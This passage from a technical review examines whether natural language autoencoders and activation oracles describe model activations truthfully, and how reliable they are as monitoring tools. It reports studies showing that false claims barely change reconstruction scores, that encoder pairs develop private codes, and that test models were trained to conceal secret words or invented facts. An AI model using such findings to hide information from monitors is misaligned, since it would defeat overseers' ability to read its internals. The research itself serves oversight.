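The d vectors are the dictionary entries, or *features*, and b is a fixed vector. Most of the z values are zero, and λ controls how strongly training favours using fewer features. A person or another model then works out what each feature means from the texts that activate it. In principle, the features could cover everything in an activation, including facts that nobody thought to look for, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that they do. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features,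 some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. A rare but important fact is therefore easy to miss. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that a linear formula could predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activation, so the error is not pure noise.

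The supervised alternative is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes/no classifications and predictions of nearby text. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that used the model's internals.

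An oracle is useful for detecting information loss when the user knows what to ask. It can directly answer "Does the patient have a drug allergy?", whereas an NLA's description may not mention allergies at all. But the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle might infer that a user is Irish from several clues in an activation, even if the target model never made that inference. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that an oracle can decode the words near an activation and answer from those. In that case, a correct answer about an allergy would show that the activation held some of the nearby wording, but not that the model had understood that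 the patient must avoid penicillin.

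## Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

Training a natural language autoencoder rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor produce the right vector, and a partly false description can do this. Several studies in 2026 tested how much a good reconstruction indicates about whether individual statements are true. This matters for detecting information loss because a drug allergy or a user's instruction may appear in only one of many statements.

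### Identifying an activation is not describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that identifying an activation, so that a reader could pick it out from others, is separate from explaining what it does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

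An experiment on the model could distinguish the two explanations. If the activation does lead the model to soften bad news, suppressing that activation should make the model blunter. Reconstruction does not test predictions like this.

### One false claim or a completely different description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions that reconstruct well are also true, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA described one activation near the end of each of 40 chatbot conversations. The reconstructor then turned each description and up to eight alternatives into vectors. In each comparison, the vector at the smaller angle to the real activation counted as the better reconstruction.

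Some alternatives were descriptions of other conversations. The rest were copies of the original description in which another model had changed one, two or four claims. In one copy, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same. The rewriting model often substituted a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so a judge model removed the copies whose meaning had not changed.

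The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. They won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with the altered copies, depending on the number of changed claims. When a single claim was changed, they won 60.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which is consistent with chance. When one word was swapped using each of six mechanical methods, which did not necessarily make any claim false, they won 48% to 51%. These results suggest that the reconstructor is only slightly sensitive to meaning.

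The reconstructor identified activations almost as well from the altered copies as from the originals. When it had to match a description to one of 40 activations, it succeeded 94.9% of the time with the altered copies and 95.0% with the originals.

Unfamiliar wording does not explain the result. When an outside model paraphrased the descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstruction typically moved 2.1% as far as it would have if another conversation's description had been swapped in. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. Anthropic's paraphrasing tests had also found little sign of a private vocabulary.

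### Why a single false detail can escape

The angles between the vectors explain why the false claims were so hard to detect. The reconstruction from an original description missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the description moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees. The movement was also almost at right angles to the existing error (87.8 degrees), so it took the reconstruction sideways and hardly any further from its target. Pythagoras's theorem gives a good approximation at these angles:

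new error ≈ √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The error grows by about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for one false claim. A description of a different conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

A false detail normally moves the reconstruction sideways relative to the target. Each of these activations has 3,584 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To raise the error by the full 1.6 degrees, a false detail would have to move the reconstruction directly away from the target, and nothing in the training objective favors that direction. Denamganaï estimates that an edit would have to change about 62 tokens to move the reconstruction as far as its existing error.

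Rewording a true description often increases reconstruction error more than adding a false claim does. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as one false claim, although a few paraphrases accounted for much of the increase. An alarm based on reconstruction error would therefore tend to react more to new wording than to an error such as "hypercholesterolemia" in place of "hypertension", one of the changes tested.

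### How much the weak evidence is worth

Weak evidence about individual statements can still be useful when there is a lot of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true statements raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and that statements recurring at neighbouring positions were more often true. If a single check picks the true version 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent checks would be right about 85% of the time. Checks on the same activation or its neighbours are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

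Šekrst and Geld think that the deletion test measures closeness to the topic. True statements may do best because they are usually the closest, which would also explain why related false statements did better than unrelated ones. They add that if the score penalised falsehood, false statements should have become rarer during training, which did not happen.

Their explanation is convincing, but the aggregate evidence still has some value, since statements close to the topic are more likely to be true. The explanation is a bigger problem for statements about a model's goals or reasoning, which neither Anthropic's deletion test nor Denamganaï's comparisons covered. To detect information loss, we mostly need statements about the source, which a reader can check against it.

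Šekrst and Geld also propose testing single statements with the editing method from Anthropic's rhyme experiment. If editing a clause does not move the rebuilt vector, the reconstruction score does not support the clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the vector does move, the researcher checks whether adding the difference between the original and edited vectors changes the model's behaviour as the clause predicts. In the invented discharge note, the edit might replace "penicillin allergy" with "no allergies", and the researcher would check whether the model starts to recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. This test needs no labels, but someone has to work out what each clause predicts.

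### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner went further and trained an NLA on false descriptions from the start. As Denamganaï explains, they trained two versions that differed only in the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start. Claude wrote its usual descriptions for one version and false statements related to the text for the other. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, and a language model judged how many of their statements were plausible given the text.

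| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final descriptions differed about tenfold in plausibility but hardly at all in FVE. In the usual version, training for better reconstruction also made the statements less plausible.

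Reinforcement learning did remove material unrelated to the text. Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every warm-start description declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training rounds. The sentence was the same in every description, so it took up limited space without helping to tell activations apart. A false statement related to the text can still help, because it varies with the text.

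A few correct details may account for most of a good reconstruction. Even Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the paragraph about the final token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The percentages may not apply to larger systems, because their experiments used one small model and fewer documents than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 got far more statements right.

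They do, however, expose a weakness in Denamganaï's comparisons, which treated the NLA's own descriptions as true. Denamganaï used an NLA for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. If most of its statements were also false, many comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect detector could have scored close to 50%. The angle measurements do not depend on the descriptions being true.

### Reversing one claim at a time

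Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on each specific claim in a description. The study first puts the reconstruction score on a common scale:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine of the angle between the reconstruction and the activation, after the average activation is subtracted from both. The floor is the average cosine when reconstructions and activations come from different texts. The score is 0 for a reconstruction at chance level and 1 for a perfect one. With a floor of 0.2, for example, a cosine of 0.84 gives a score of 0.8.

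A language model then changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description alone. The drop in the score is

Δr = r(description) − r(description with the claim changed)

Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. A language model has to write the edits, but the test needs no labels and no judgement about whether the claim is true. Masking the claim with neutral words instead gave nearly the same results and did not require a language model.

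On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions averaged a score of 0.84, yet only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That share rose to 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and fell to 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The score depended mostly on the general topic. It was still 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, but fell to 0.04 when neutral words replaced all the content words.

The 2% figure is a lower bound. When Dingeto looked for a topic known to be in the activation, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The first model Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits. Most of the other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Gemma-4-12B, which wrote the edits for the final results, got 99.3% of them right. Lei and Liu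 addressed a similar problem by matching the lengths of their deletions.

Dingeto also used probes to look for the missing details in the activations. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the general topic. Dingeto concludes that most of the details were absent from the activation at that position. Failed probes are only weak evidence of absence, and some details emerged in later layers. For claims that the NLA got wrong, the correct word was among the model's 50 most likely next tokens in 0.6% of cases at the NLA's layer and 10.1% at a later one.

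### When false words carry true information

A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on artificial stories, in which a template determined every fact. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA read an activation from before the last two events, and its description scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | Correct answer | Drop in score when changed |
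|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| carrying a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| goes on to paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| finds a shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently developed a private code, in which "market" could help rebuild an activation from a story about a forest. Anthropic's paraphrasing tests could not rule out this kind of meaning-based code, which appeared in all five runs with standard training.

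Dingeto exposed them with a second reconstructor, trained without any descriptions from the original pair so that it could not have learned the pair's code. The share of grounded claims in the affected categories then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. NLA users could apply the same check to real text without labels, but they would need to train another reconstructor.

### Training the target model to keep facts readable

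Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to restructure its sentences and its claims were no better grounded. The study therefore proposes changing the target model itself. The method is called RECAP, but it has nothing to do with the agent-training method of the same name. During training, simple linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count against the model:

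Loss = next-token loss + w · classifier loss

The weight w controls how strongly training favours keeping the chosen facts readable. After this training, new probes read those facts in the artificial stories with 100% accuracy, new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model so that a classifier could tell which had appeared recently. New probes detected the recent words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats, which could be due to chance, but with 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When a new NLA named words from the text, it was right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about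 6% without RECAP. More than half of the words it named were still wrong, so reading the probe directly was more reliable than reading the description.

The probe can also check the description. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word with the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. The drop was about 87% smaller than for a random false word. With RECAP, the probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.952. Without RECAP, its AUROC was 0.508, no better than guessing.

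The text supplies the correct answers for training, so RECAP needs neither human labels nor a judge model. But developers have to choose in advance which facts to protect. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set, so a hospital that protected the names of common drugs could still miss an unusual one.

The benefit also fades if training continues without the classifiers. On one group of chosen words, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.827 after 250 further steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the 0.770 of an ordinary model. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.849. The model also doesn't necessarily use a fact that a probe can read. When Dingeto intervened on the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

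### Better reconstruction, less useful descriptions

Training an NLA for longer does not solve these problems. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and repeatedly tested what their descriptions revealed. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but two of the scores declined. One measured whether a description mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without writing out its reasoning, and the other whether it revealed the period in which a book was written.

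The likely reason is that a description has a limited length, so a detail that helps the reconstructor more can replace one that helps an investigator. Other scores stayed flat, while the descriptions became better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. A developer therefore can't use FVE alone to decide when to stop training, and the best stopping point may depend on how the descriptions will be used.

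Bazzani and Mossing then added a direct reward for accuracy. For 50 more rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text so far and four possible continuations, and gave it a mark s from 1 to 9. The new reward was

reward = reconstruction reward + β · (s − 5) / 4

with β set so that the accuracy marks accounted for about half of the variation in reward. This substantially increased the share of true statements. The only clear loss was that descriptions less often mentioned a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

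When the researchers penalised false statements throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description located the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago. The NLA with the longer accuracy training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The second description is more accurate, but it would fit many events. Similarly, "a patient with a medical history" is true of almost every hospital record and would not show whether a model had retained the allergy.

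The accuracy reward also requires a judge model, though the method otherwise needs no judgement of truth. The judge was told to ignore statements about the model's own reasoning, so it can check only statements about the text. Denamganaï suggests another change to the objective, which would reward the NLA for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones. That would require training pairs in which a person or model had already judged which description was true. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes rewarding exact string matches, which could remove the need for a judge but would give no credit for correct paraphrases.

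Measuring accuracy and informativeness separately would show when a description stays accurate only by being vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes one such evaluation, which tests what a model can predict from the description without seeing the source and separately checks each claim against the source.

### Averaging activations over a long passage

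To make long transcripts affordable, Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA on averages of neighbouring activations. They scale each activation to the same length and then calculate

h̄(t) = (1/w) · Σ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

where t is the last position in the window and w is the number of positions it covers. During training, three quarters of the examples used a single position and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256. With windows of 256 tokens, a 32,000-token history needs 125 descriptions instead of 32,000.

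The effect of averaging on a piece of content depends on how many positions contain it. Content at one position out of 256 shrinks to 1/256 of its strength, while content at every position keeps its full strength. Unrelated content partly cancels out, and if it behaves like independent random noise, its size falls by a factor of √256, or 16. Content spread over the whole window then stands out 16 times more clearly, and content at one position stands out 16 times less clearly.

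Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests show this contrast. In one, models with a secret word revealed it mainly at the start of their replies, and the NLA found it less often with every increase in window size. In the other, a broken tool prevented the model from finding a fact, so it invented one. Signs of this were present throughout the invented passage, and the NLA detected them more often as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the passage. Results in this second test varied widely between training runs, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

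Training on averages improved the recovery of secret words from wide windows, but it could not remove the dilution. Averaging is therefore useful for finding out what a long stretch of an agent's history was about, but it is a poor way to check whether the agent still represents an instruction the user gave only once. Finding that instruction would probably require reading single positions and knowing which ones to read.
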